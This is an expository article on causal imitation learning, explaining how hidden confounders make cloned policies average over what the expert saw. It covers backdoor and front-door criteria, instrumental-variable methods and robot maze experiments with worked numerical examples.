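# Imitating an expert who knows more: hidden confounders, copied actions and self-delusion

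## What does an imitator lose when the expert sees more than it does?

Imitation learning teaches a machine to act by showing it recorded behaviour, instead of writing rules for it or scoring its attempts. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs. The *expert* is the person or program whose behaviour was recorded, and the *imitator* is the system that learns from the recording. The expert need not be especially good at the task. The imitator learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation may include the *history*, meaning the past observations and actions that the imitator can use when it chooses.

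The simplest method is *behavioral cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation. Given dashboard video and a log of the pedals and steering wheel, the model learns to predict what the driver did from what the camera recorded. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to define good driving.

An imitator has trouble learning from a recording of a human driver when the driver knows something that the recording lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a car horn. Human drivers hear horns and screeching tyres and react to them, while many self-driving systems work only from cameras or lidar (laser range-finding). The recording then shows the driver braking but not the reason. The same happens when a parked van hides a pedestrian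 from the camera but not from the driver.

### The best clone averages over what it cannot see

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horn sounds in 2% of the recorded moments on a stretch of clear road. The driver brakes whenever a horn sounds and never otherwise, but the picture looks the same either way. The best prediction from the picture alone is a 2% chance of braking. A clone that samples from this prediction brakes at random 2% of the time, whether or not a horn sounds, while one that always takes the most likely action never brakes.

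Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version, which they call policy averaging. Write $o$ for what the imitator observes, $u$ for what only the expert observes, and $\pi_E(a\mid o,u)$ for the expert's policy. Cloning usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. For one fixed observation $o$, a model that predicts the distribution $q$ pays on average

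$$-\sum_a \Big[\sum_u P(u\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid o,u)\Big]\log q(a).$$

The $q$ that makes an expression of this shape smallest is the bracket itself, so the best possible clone is

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid o)=\sum_u P(u\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid o,u).$$

The clone learns the expert's policy averaged over the hidden variable $u$, with each value of $u$ weighted by how often it accompanies the observation $o$ in the training data. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the clone's the *imitation gap*.

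The proof already assumes that the clone's model can represent any function of $o$ and that training finds the optimum. A larger model therefore doesn't help, because no function of the picture can separate two moments whose pictures are identical. More recordings of the same sort only give a more precise estimate of the 2%. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020), which aims to make policies hard to copy, arrives at the same average and treats it as the best case for a copier with infinite data.

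More *kinds* of information can help, though. In the worked version of the horn example by Kumor and colleagues, three variables describe the cars ahead, behind and to the side. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the horn sounds exactly when an odd number of them are 1. The driver scores 1 by reacting to the horn. An imitator that sees all three variables can't hear the horn, but it can work out whether the horn is sounding and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, the other two variables give no information about the horn, and every policy scores 0.5 on average. A missing variable therefore hurts the imitator only to the extent that it can't be inferred from the rest of the record.

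Hidden information also harms the imitator only where the expert uses it. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider driving data that omits the speed limit. A clone trained on this data tends towards an average of the expert's speeds, and could crash on winding roads or cause jams on highways. In heavy traffic the limit no longer affects what the driver does, so there the clone can match the expert.

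An averaged policy is often a poor one even for someone who lacks the expert's information. In a puzzle by Weihs and colleagues, one door opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Every other door opens freely, but only one of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. Someone who doesn't know should learn the code by trial and error and collect 1 every time. The clone never sees the expert touch the coded door, so it misses this safe option and picks among the others at random. With four doors in all, its average reward is −2/3.

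Their second example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there, while the imitator sees only a few cells around itself. An agent that doesn't know where the goal is should pick a direction, keep walking, and turn round if that end is empty. But the imitator has seen "left" and "right" equally often in cells that look alike, so it picks between them at random at every step until an end comes into view. A random walk like this takes 81 steps on average to get nine cells from its start. When Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version, the students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own, so a better-informed expert can be a worse teacher. Robotics researchers still use the averaged expert as a yardstick, as in the analysis in *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on teaching robots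 to search for objects.

### Seeing an action and taking one

In causal inference, a *confounder* is a variable that influences two others, creating an association between them that doesn't come from either one affecting the other. It is *hidden* if it is missing from the record. The pedestrian behind the van, for example, influences both whether the driver brakes and whether braking was the right thing to do. A *causal diagram* is a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here, the arrows go from pedestrian to braking, from pedestrian to outcome, and from braking to outcome.

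*Conditioning* on an action, as in $P(y\mid x)$, means looking only at the recorded cases in which someone took action $x$. An *intervention*, written $do(x)$, means setting the action to $x$ regardless of what would normally determine it. On the diagram, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into $x$.

Observing an action and forcing it can give different answers about its outcome, as in this example adapted from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. A fair coin decides whether a pedestrian is in the road ($U=1$) or not ($U=0$). The driver brakes exactly when there is one, so $X=U$. The outcome is good ($Y=1$) if the car brakes for a pedestrian or drives on along an empty road, and bad otherwise. Every recorded outcome is good, so $P(Y=1\mid X=1)=1$. If we force the car to brake regardless, nobody is there half the time, so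 $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=0.5$. The braking is physically the same, but the recorded braking happened only when a pedestrian was there, whereas forced braking happens either way. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, label the two activities "seeing" and "doing", and their sample question for doing is whether the vehicle will avoid an accident if it brakes hard.

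A deployed imitator always intervenes, because its own policy replaces whatever moved the expert. Matching the recorded action frequencies perfectly therefore doesn't ensure good results. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with traffic data that drones film from above. The driver behind responds to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone can't see the light. In their numerical example, the imitator exactly reproduces the recorded probability of each action given the visible variables, yet it earns 0.5 while the human earns 1.

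They also prove that cloning, which copies the recorded probabilities of the expert's actions, reproduces the expert's performance if the imitator has every variable that directly influences the expert's action and no hidden confounder affects that action. The standard guarantees for imitation learning depend on a condition of this sort. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, call it "No Unobserved Confounders" and observe that realistic systems rarely satisfy it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, describe equal access to information as an "unstated assumption" in much of the field. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an imitator with the right recorded variables can sometimes match the expert without seeing everything the expert sees. The causal diagram determines when this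 is possible.

### Learning from the expert's recordings or from one's own behaviour

Behavioral cloning is *off-policy* imitation, which means the imitator learns only from recordings of the expert. *On-policy* imitation also uses data from the imitator's own behaviour. The distinction matters even if nothing is hidden from the imitator, because its mistakes change what it sees next. If an imitator driving a car drifts towards the kerb, it sees the road from positions that a competent driver never recorded, and its predictions get even worse.

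Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert reached, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ more mistakes than the expert over a task of $T$ steps. For some problems, the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of $T$. With one error per thousand decisions and a hundred steps, the bound is 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

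Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A first policy is trained on the expert's recordings and then allowed to act. The expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, these labels are added to the old data, and the policy is retrained on everything. This process is repeated, and after enough rounds the extra cost is roughly at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on the situations collected along the way, and $u$ is an upper limit on the cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost therefore grows in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert can recover from the imitator's mistakes.

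That guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ grows, and a hidden variable sets a minimum for $\epsilon$. An expert who hears the horn will label one picture "brake" and an identical picture "carry on", however the imitator reached those situations. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots whose teacher has full knowledge of the scene. The averaging result holds for any distribution of situations, including DAgger's, so the clone that DAgger produces is still an average of the expert's behaviour.

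DAgger does remove the compounding of errors, which matters more when something is hidden. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues point out that an imitator that can't reproduce the expert, whether because of missing observations or for another reason, always has some error left to compound. If there are also situations the expert never visits, they argue that growth with $T^2$ is inevitable in the worst case unless the imitator can query the expert again. DAgger therefore needs an expert on call, which is often impractical with human drivers because they would have to give quick, demanding corrections to a car that isn't responding to them.

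### Who saw the missing variable

The failure to expect depends on whether the expert had the information that the imitator lacks. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden variables on this basis, and its example of airline ticket prices has both kinds in one dataset. The people who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data leave out. Operating costs are also missing from the data and affect the final price, but the price-setters don't know them when they choose the margin.

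When only the expert saw the variable, as with the seasons or the horn, the clone averages the expert's behaviour over the variable's possible values. The history may help narrow down the hidden value, so Shao and colleagues aim for the expert's policy averaged over whatever the history leaves uncertain. But using the history can also mislead the imitator. In the recordings, past actions reveal what the expert knew. Once the imitator is acting, the past actions are its own, and if it still reads them as the expert's, it treats its own guesses as evidence, which is called self-delusion.

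When neither the expert nor the imitator sees a variable, such as the operating costs, the clone learns its effect on prices as if it were part of the expert's policy, and so reproduces price movements that nobody chose. In a toy environment modelled on the airline case, Shao and colleagues found that algorithms fail to imitate the expert correctly if they don't distinguish hidden variables the expert sees from those it doesn't.

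An imitator can go wrong even when it has all the information the expert had, if its data also reveal past actions. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the previous action strongly predicts the next one, and the imitator may learn to repeat itself instead of watching the traffic light (the copycat problem). Spencer and colleagues argue that this involves no true confounder. When every variable is recorded, the expert's action distribution is the same whether a situation is observed or imposed, $P(a\mid s)=P(a\mid do(s))$, and unlimited data covering every situation would let plain cloning recover the expert's policy. Real datasets are finite and contain few examples of a driver who brakes by mistake and then stops braking, so an imitator that brakes once for no reason tends to keep braking.

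## When can an imitator match an expert whose reasons are partly hidden?

In the horn example, an imitator with three cameras matched the driver perfectly, while an imitator with two did no better than a coin flip. Zhang and colleagues found a test that tells such cases apart using only the causal diagram.

The test needs a definition of success. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the outcome or reward, which imitation data usually don't include. The expert's outcomes have some distribution $P(y)$. An imitator replaces the expert's way of choosing $X$ with its own policy $\pi$, which can use only recorded variables, and its outcomes have the distribution $P(y\mid do(\pi))$. The expert's performance is *imitable* if the recorded data determine a policy for which

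$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=P(y)$$

in every possible world that fits the diagram. A diagram leaves open how strong each influence is and in what direction it works, so a great many worlds fit it. The policy has to work in all of them because the imitator doesn't know which one it is in.

This standard only requires the imitator to match the expert's results, so a perfect copy of a bad driver meets it. Nobody has to know how good the driver is. If $Y$ isn't recorded, even unlimited data can't reveal a policy's average reward, but the imitator can sometimes be certain that its reward will match the expert's.

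### The backdoor condition for policies

A *path* in a diagram is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path can carry an association between its two ends. Using (conditioning on) a common cause or an intermediate step on the path blocks it. A *collider* is a variable that two arrows on the path point into. It blocks the path unless we use it or something it influences.

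The condition is that some set $\mathbf{Z}$ of recorded variables that the imitator can use, called an *adjustment set*, blocks every path from the action $X$ to $Y$ that remains after deleting all arrows leaving $X$. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effect, so any remaining association between $X$ and $Y$ comes from something else. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement the π-backdoor criterion. The example of the pedestrian behind the van fails it, because nothing recorded lies on the path from braking through the pedestrian to the outcome.

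If an adjustment set exists, the imitator should clone the expert using only the variables in it. The expert's outcomes then break down as

$$P(y)=\sum_{x,\mathbf{z}}P(\mathbf{z})\,P(x\mid \mathbf{z})\,P(y\mid do(x),\mathbf{z}).$$

The clone uses $P(x\mid\mathbf{z})$ as its policy and leaves the other two factors unchanged, so its outcomes have the same distribution as the expert's. The condition matters for the last factor because, if a path were still open, the outcome after the expert's action would differ from the outcome after the same action by the clone.

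### A recorded variable can do harm

Giving the imitator every recorded variable can hurt its performance, as in this example. Two fair coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$, are hidden from the imitator. The recorded variable $Z$ is 1 if both coins are 1 and 0 otherwise. The expert sees $U_1$ and plays $X=U_1$, and the reward is 1 when $X$ differs from $U_2$.

A clone that uses $Z$ learns to play 1 whenever $Z=1$, since the expert always did. When $Z=0$, the expert played 1 in one case out of three, so the clone plays 1 with probability 1/3. A clone that ignores $Z$ plays 1 half the time. The four combinations of coins are equally likely:

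| $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $Z$ | Expert's reward | Average reward, clone using $Z$ | Average reward, clone ignoring $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The clone earns less than the expert if it uses $Z$, but exactly as much as the expert if it ignores $Z$. In the graph $X\leftarrow U_1\rightarrow Z\leftarrow U_2\rightarrow Y$, $Z$ is a collider, so the path is blocked until the imitator uses $Z$. The expert's action is unrelated to $U_2$. The clone that uses $Z$ plays 1 more often when $Z=1$, which happens only when $U_2=1$, so its action tends to agree with $U_2$, and it earns nothing when they agree.

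Choosing the clone that best predicts the expert's actions would pick the wrong one, because one can guess the expert's action correctly 75% of the time with $Z$ and 50% without it. Someone who knew the reward could earn 3/4 by playing the opposite of $Z$, but an imitator couldn't learn this from the expert's recorded actions.

### Finding the right variables

The number of possible adjustment sets grows exponentially with the number of recorded variables, but checking one is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that if any adjustment set exists, then the set of all recorded variables that the imitator can use and that influence the outcome, directly or through other variables, is one. To check it, collect those variables, delete the arrows out of the action, and see whether any path from the action to the outcome is still open. In the coin example, $Z$ influences nothing, so the set is empty.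 The collider blocks the only remaining path, so the test passes with a clone that ignores $Z$. Jamshidi and colleagues add that smaller adjustment sets are better in practice because they make better use of limited data, and that efficient algorithms can find the smallest one.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the highway drone data that also recorded whether the car on the left was braking. That braking is a collider, like $Z$, because it depended on both the hidden tail light, which the driver also used, and the weather, which affected the reward. The absolute differences in probability between the imitator's and the expert's outcome distributions added up to 0.0018 for a clone that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for a clone that also used the left car's braking.

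A failed test means that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. For example, suppose we change the coin example so that $Z$ is 1 when the coins differ, and the reward is 1 when an even number of $X$, $Z$ and $U_2$ are 1. The expert still plays $X=U_1$ and always earns 1, because each coin enters the sum $X+Z+U_2$ twice and cancels out. The imitator earns 1 only when its action equals $U_1$. Knowing $Z$ doesn't help it guess $U_1$, so it earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. The test fails here because using $Z$ opens the path through the collider, while ignoring $Z$ leaves the path $X\leftarrow U_1\rightarrow Z\rightarrow Y$ open.

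The general proof builds a world of this kind for every diagram that fails the test. One such world is enough to rule out the guarantee, which has to hold in every world that fits the diagram. The imitator may do much better in the actual world.

### Several decisions in a row

A driver makes many decisions, and an early mistake can spoil a later decision or be corrected by it. Kumor and colleagues show that the standard backdoor test for a series of actions doesn't work for imitators. We can add a second action, $X_2$, to the modified coin example, with the expert using it to copy $Z$ and the reward depending on $X_2$ instead of $Z$. The test passes, but the imitator earns 1/2 while the expert earns 1. The test assumes that someone fixes all the actions in advance, but an imitator's second action responds to $Z$, which depends on $U_1$, and this opens a path from the first action to the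 reward.

Their own criterion works backwards from the last action, checking each action in a diagram where all later actions already follow the imitator's policy. An action passes if it meets the backdoor condition in that diagram or no longer influences the outcome.

The second way of passing covers mistakes that a later action makes harmless. In an invented example that fits one of their diagrams, the expert sees a hidden coin $U$ and plays $X_1=U$. The record then shows $W$, a copy of $X_1$, and $Z$, a copy of $U$. The expert looks at $W$ and plays $X_2=W$, and the reward is 1 if $X_2$ equals $Z$ and 0 otherwise. The expert always earns 1. The imitator can't see $U$, so it has to guess $X_1$. If it then plays $X_2=W$, as the expert did, it repeats a wrong guess half the time and earns 1/2 on average. If it plays $X_2=Z$, it always earns 1. The expert never looked at $Z$, so asking the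 expert which variable it used would lead the imitator to choose $W$, the wrong one.

Kumor and colleagues prove that their criterion is necessary and sufficient, and their algorithm finds suitable variables for every action in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the diagram. They also drew 10,000 random worlds for each of several small diagrams. In the diagram behind this example, the clone's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04% with their choice of variables, 0.26% with every recorded variable, and 0.27% with the recorded variables that the expert used. These losses are small, and the likely reason is that the proofs rely on carefully arranged worlds, while a randomly drawn world probably contains few hidden influences that line up as badly.

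### When the test fails

The recorded data can rule out many of the worlds that a diagram allows, so imitation may be possible even where the diagram alone can't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable influences both the expert's action and the outcome, so the backdoor condition fails. The action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable $W$, which the hidden variable doesn't touch. If the outcome is also recorded, the effect of forcing an action can then be computed by the *front-door formula*:

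$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid w,x')\,P(x').$$

The first factor is the effect of the action on $W$. The inner sum is the effect of $W$ on the outcome, averaged over the expert's actions so that the hidden variable doesn't distort it. In the paper's example, the expert plays 1 in 18% of cases and gets a good outcome in 82%, the same rate as always playing 0. An ordinary clone that also plays 1 in 18% of cases gets a good outcome in only about 70%.

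Usually the reward isn't recorded, and the method needs a stand-in: a recorded variable $S$ through which the action's whole influence on the reward passes. If the imitator reproduces the distribution of $S$, it also reproduces the distribution of the reward. When the action and $S$ are both 0 or 1, the imitator should play 1 with probability

$$\pi(1)=\frac{P(S{=}1)-P(S{=}1\mid do(X{=}0))}{P(S{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))-P(S{=}1\mid do(X{=}0))}.$$

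If this value is below 0 or above 1, no such policy exists. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach using images of handwritten digits as $W$. The distance between the imitator's outcome distribution and the expert's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning. Unlike the backdoor test, the method requires estimating whole distributions from the data, and it works only if the action has no other route to the reward.

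We may also know that some influences exist only in certain circumstances, which is called *context-specific independence*. Jamshidi and colleagues mark the arrows of the diagram with the contexts in which they disappear. For example, the arrow from the speed limit to the driver's speed disappears in heavy traffic. The expert's performance is imitable overall only if it is imitable in each context separately. An imitator that can't see the speed limit may match the expert in heavy traffic, but it still fails overall because it fails on an open road.

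A task can be imitable as a whole if a hidden variable affects the expert's action and the outcome in different contexts. Suppose the variable affects the driver only in light traffic and affects the outcome only in heavy traffic. An ordinary diagram shows both arrows, so the task fails the test. But the two effects never occur together, so a clone that uses the traffic level matches the expert. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability with such knowledge is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist, whereas the ordinary case takes a single check. Passing their separate check in every context is always necessary for imitability, but it is sufficient only under an additional assumption about the diagram.

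In 2024, Kangrui Ruan and colleagues instead used *partial identification*, which works with the whole range of values the data allow when the data don't determine a quantity exactly. Tagor and colleagues report that this approach can let an imitator outperform its expert, which the definition of imitability doesn't require.

### A robot with a compass in the wind

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on small problems. Tagor and colleagues (July 2026) tested them on simulated robots that walk through mazes. One robot, the "ant", has eight controllable joints and up to 1,000 steps to reach its goal. Neither the expert nor the imitator observes the wind that pushes the robot. The expert knows which way the robot's body faces. The imitator instead has a compass whose reading depends on both the body's direction and the wind.

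The compass has the same position in the diagram as $Z$ in the coin example, with the body's direction and the wind as the two coins. The compass doesn't influence the robot's movement. If the wind during the recordings happens to make the needle point east when the expert turns right, a clone that uses the compass learns to turn right when the needle points east, and walks into walls when the wind changes. Another version has 2,000 steps and a humanoid robot with 21 joints. Hidden earth tremors replace the wind, and a vibration sensor replaces the compass.

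The researchers compared four learning methods, each with all the recorded variables and again with only an adjustment set, which leaves out the compass or vibration sensor:

- Behavioral cloning (BC), whose causal version is Causal BC.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the imitator when the two are hard to tell apart. Ruan and colleagues developed Causal GAIL in 2023.
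- SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), which gives every step in the expert's recordings a reward of 1 and every step of the imitator's own a reward of 0, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Tagor and colleagues introduced Causal SQIL.
- IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), which learns estimates of how valuable each action is in the long run, and derives from them a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Causal IQ-Learn is also new.

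Tagor and colleagues call SQIL and IQ-Learn off-policy because they can reuse stored steps from earlier versions of the policy. If the term means learning only from the expert's recordings, only BC is off-policy here, because the other three methods also act in the maze during training.

Calculating the adjustment sets exactly is slow for long tasks, because the history that might matter grows with every step. For 2,000 steps it took 4.1 hours. Tagor and colleagues instead solve the problem for a short stretch of $k+1$ steps and reuse the result as a sliding window, which takes seconds. They prove that this gives valid adjustment sets if the causal structure is the same at every step and no relevant influence, including influence through chains of hidden confounders, reaches back more than $k$ steps.

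They argue that simulated physics satisfies both assumptions, since the next position depends on the current position and forces. But a hidden wind that blew steadily for longer than the window would violate the first assumption, because it would link moments far apart. They used a window of 10 steps for the ant and 2 for the humanoid. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, while most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

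The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal after the researchers changed how the wind or tremors behaved:

| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal BC | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
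| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| BC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the ant experiments, every method that used the compass failed completely, while every method that left it out reached the goal at least sometimes. But choosing the right variables wasn't enough in longer tasks. Causal BC drifted away from the expert's route and couldn't get back, and Causal GAIL rarely got far enough into the large maze to learn its later part. The results from the large humanoid maze are weak evidence, because even the expert succeeded in only 7% of attempts and the other methods had only 100 attempts each.

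The imitator can't fully meet the backdoor condition in these mazes, because it doesn't know the robot's direction or, for the humanoid, its speed. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the remaining variables are informative enough for a good approximation. The results support this argument for the ant, but the guarantee of matching the expert doesn't apply.

The size of the gap also depends on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. With the disturbance at 15% of full strength, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn each solved the medium ant maze about 80% of the time while using the compass, similar to the causal methods' 77% to 87%. At 50% strength, SQIL and IQ-Learn fell to zero. When the wind behaved as it had in the expert's recordings, the versions with and without the compass did about equally well.

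Tagor and colleagues give a small example showing that performance in training can reveal little about later failures. A traveller chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds three times out of four. The expert takes whichever route it is facing. With wind a quarter of the time, the expert and a clone that ignores the compass both succeed in 75% of cases, and a clone that uses the compass succeeds in 72%. With wind three quarters of the time, the expert and the clone that ignores the compass succeed in 58% of cases, and the clone that uses it in 52%. If the clone that uses the compass always takes the expert's most likely action, as many trained policies do, its success rate falls from 69% to 40% between the two wind conditions.

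Giving some recorded situations more weight during training doesn't solve this, because the best prediction of the expert's action at each compass reading stays the same no matter how often that reading appears in the data.

### Who draws the diagram?

All of these methods need someone to supply the causal diagram, and nobody has a complete one for a real road or hospital. Kumor and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach but call it "a fundamental requirement", because an agent that acts in a world with hidden variables has to get the extra knowledge from somewhere.

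The coin example confirms them. Suppose that in a second world nothing is hidden. The expert sees $Z$, always plays 1 when $Z=1$, and plays 1 a third of the time when $Z=0$. The reward is 1 when $X$ equals $Z$. The expert and a clone that uses $Z$ both average 3/4, while a clone that ignores $Z$ averages 1/2. The recorded frequencies of $Z$ and $X$ are identical in the two worlds, so no number of recordings can show which world the imitator is in, even though it must ignore $Z$ in the first and use it in the second.

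This shows that an imitator needs outside knowledge, but not that people will supply it correctly. The researchers designed the causal structure in the maze, highway and random-world experiments, so they had the right diagram. The results show how much a correct diagram helps, but not how much harm a wrong one does. A wrong diagram may also be hard to notice, since the compass caused no visible harm until the wind changed.

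However, a little knowledge can be enough. For the compass, it is enough to know that the needle doesn't move the robot, and an engineer could often say the same of a particular sensor. Being sure of every variable in a medical record is much harder, because a test result may influence the treatment, reflect a hidden illness, or both.

Tagor and colleagues point to methods that don't need a diagram. Some of these use instruments, which are variables that shift the imitator's input without otherwise affecting the recorded action. But the methods all make stronger assumptions about the hidden influence, for example that it simply adds to the expert's action or that it fades after a few steps.

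## What if neither the expert nor the imitator sees the disturbance?

Suppose a pilot tries to fly a drone in a straight line. Wind pushes the drone sideways, which changes its recorded position, and turns it away from the heading the pilot intended. A gust that lasts a while affects both the current position and the current heading. The pilot doesn't know about the gust when choosing a heading, and the recording doesn't include it either.

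*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. Airline operating costs act in the same way, since they change both the final price and the recorded profit after staff have set the margin. Software that assists a human operator can also change the commands the operator intended.

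The imitator should copy the heading the pilot intended, not the one the wind produced. In causal notation, this is $\mathbb{E}[a\mid do(s)]$, the pilot's average action if we placed the drone in situation $s$ ourselves. DAgger could find it by asking the pilot, but Swamy and colleagues recover it from recordings alone. They assume that the noise adds to the expert's action, so they don't need the backdoor condition.

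### Copying the wind along with the pilot

In their model, each action contains the current gust $w_t$ and the previous one, and the past action affects the next state through the physics $\mathcal{T}$:

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t)+w_t+w_{t-1},\qquad s_t=\mathcal{T}\big(s_{t-1},\;\pi_E(s_{t-1})+w_{t-1}+w_{t-2}\big).$$

The gust $w_{t-1}$ appears in both equations, so the state carries information about the noise in the action. Behavioral cloning therefore learns

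$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid s_t]=\pi_E(s_t)+\mathbb{E}[w_{t-1}\mid s_t],$$

and the last term generally isn't zero.

Here is an invented example. A drone starts one metre to the right or left of its line ($Z=1$ or $-1$). A gust then pushes it one metre right or left ($W=1$ or $-1$), so its position is $X=Z+W$. The pilot steers back by half the distance, but the gust is still blowing and shifts the recorded action, so $A=-X/2+W$. The four cases are equally likely:

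| Start $Z$ | Gust $W$ | Position $X$ | Recorded action $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The average action is 0 at every position. A clone that sees only the position concludes that the pilot never corrects the drone's course.

Giving the clone the history improves its predictions but makes its policy worse. A clone that knows $Z$ can work out the gust and predict every recorded action perfectly with the rule $X/2-Z$. From a given start, this rule steers further right when the wind has blown the drone further right. When the clone flies, the wind also adds to its actions, so its final action is $-Z/2+3W/2$. The pilot's was $-Z/2+W/2$, so the wind has three times the effect on the clone's action.

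Removing the noise from the policy makes sense because the world will add it again. A program that set the final ticket price itself would need another way to account for costs.

### A variable that shifts only the input

An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the input, is independent of the hidden noise, and affects the outcome only through the input. Economists have used instruments since the 1920s. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline sales. Ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a program that learns from the sales data may predict that raising prices increases sales. The price of fuel also changes ticket prices, but it doesn't affect how many people want to fly. Comparing sales when fuel is expensive and when it is cheap therefore separates the effect of the ticket price from the effect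 of the holidays.

In the drone example, the starting position $Z$ is an instrument, because the drone was there before the gust arrived. When $Z=1$, the average position is 1 and the average action is −0.5. When $Z=-1$, the averages are −1 and 0.5. The gusts cancel out within each group, so the remaining difference comes from the pilot, who steers −0.5 for every metre. For a linear relationship between variables that average zero, this is the formula

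$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[ZA]}{\mathbb{E}[ZX]}.$$

Two-stage least squares gives the same answer by predicting $X$ from $Z$ and then regressing $A$ on the predicted $X$.

### Using the past as an instrument

In the model of Swamy and colleagues, the previous state $s_{t-1}$ can serve as the instrument for the current state. It influences where the drone is now, but it came before the gust $w_{t-1}$ that affects both the current state and the current action. The imitator's policy should therefore satisfy

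$$\mathbb{E}[a_t-\pi(s_t)\mid s_{t-1}]=0,$$

which means that its errors average zero after every possible previous state. Statisticians call this a *conditional moment restriction*.

The paper proposes two ways to find such a policy. The first, DoubIL, clones the expert in the ordinary way, including the wind's effect on the actions. It then runs this clone in a simulator to generate states that could have followed each recorded state. The gusts in these simulated states are unrelated to the ones in the recorded actions. Finally, DoubIL trains a second policy to match the recorded actions from the simulated states.

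The algorithm has to average the second policy's predictions over the simulated states before comparing them with the recorded actions. The paper's short description of the algorithm omits this step, so each recorded action is fitted to a single simulated state. In the drone example, skipping the average would give a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5, because the simulated position is only a noisy substitute for the one the pilot reacted to. The implementation described in the appendix does average, using four or eight simulated samples.

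ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against a second function $f$, which tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state:

$$\min_\pi\max_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[2(a_t-\pi(s_t))f(s_{t-1})-f(s_{t-1})^2\big].$$

The best $f$ equals the policy's average error given the previous state, so the policy does best by removing any error that is predictable from that state.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the remaining average error is at most $\epsilon$, the imitator's total reward over $T$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most $c\kappa\epsilon T^2$. Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the noise distribution, and $\kappa$ is the largest possible ratio between a policy's true error and its averaged error, so it is large when the instrument is weak. The $T^2$ remains because the imitator can't query the expert after a mistake.

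They tested both methods on a simulated moon lander and two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". To create the disturbance, they added fresh random noise and the previous step's noise to the expert's actions. Both methods beat cloning on all three tasks, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert on the two robots.

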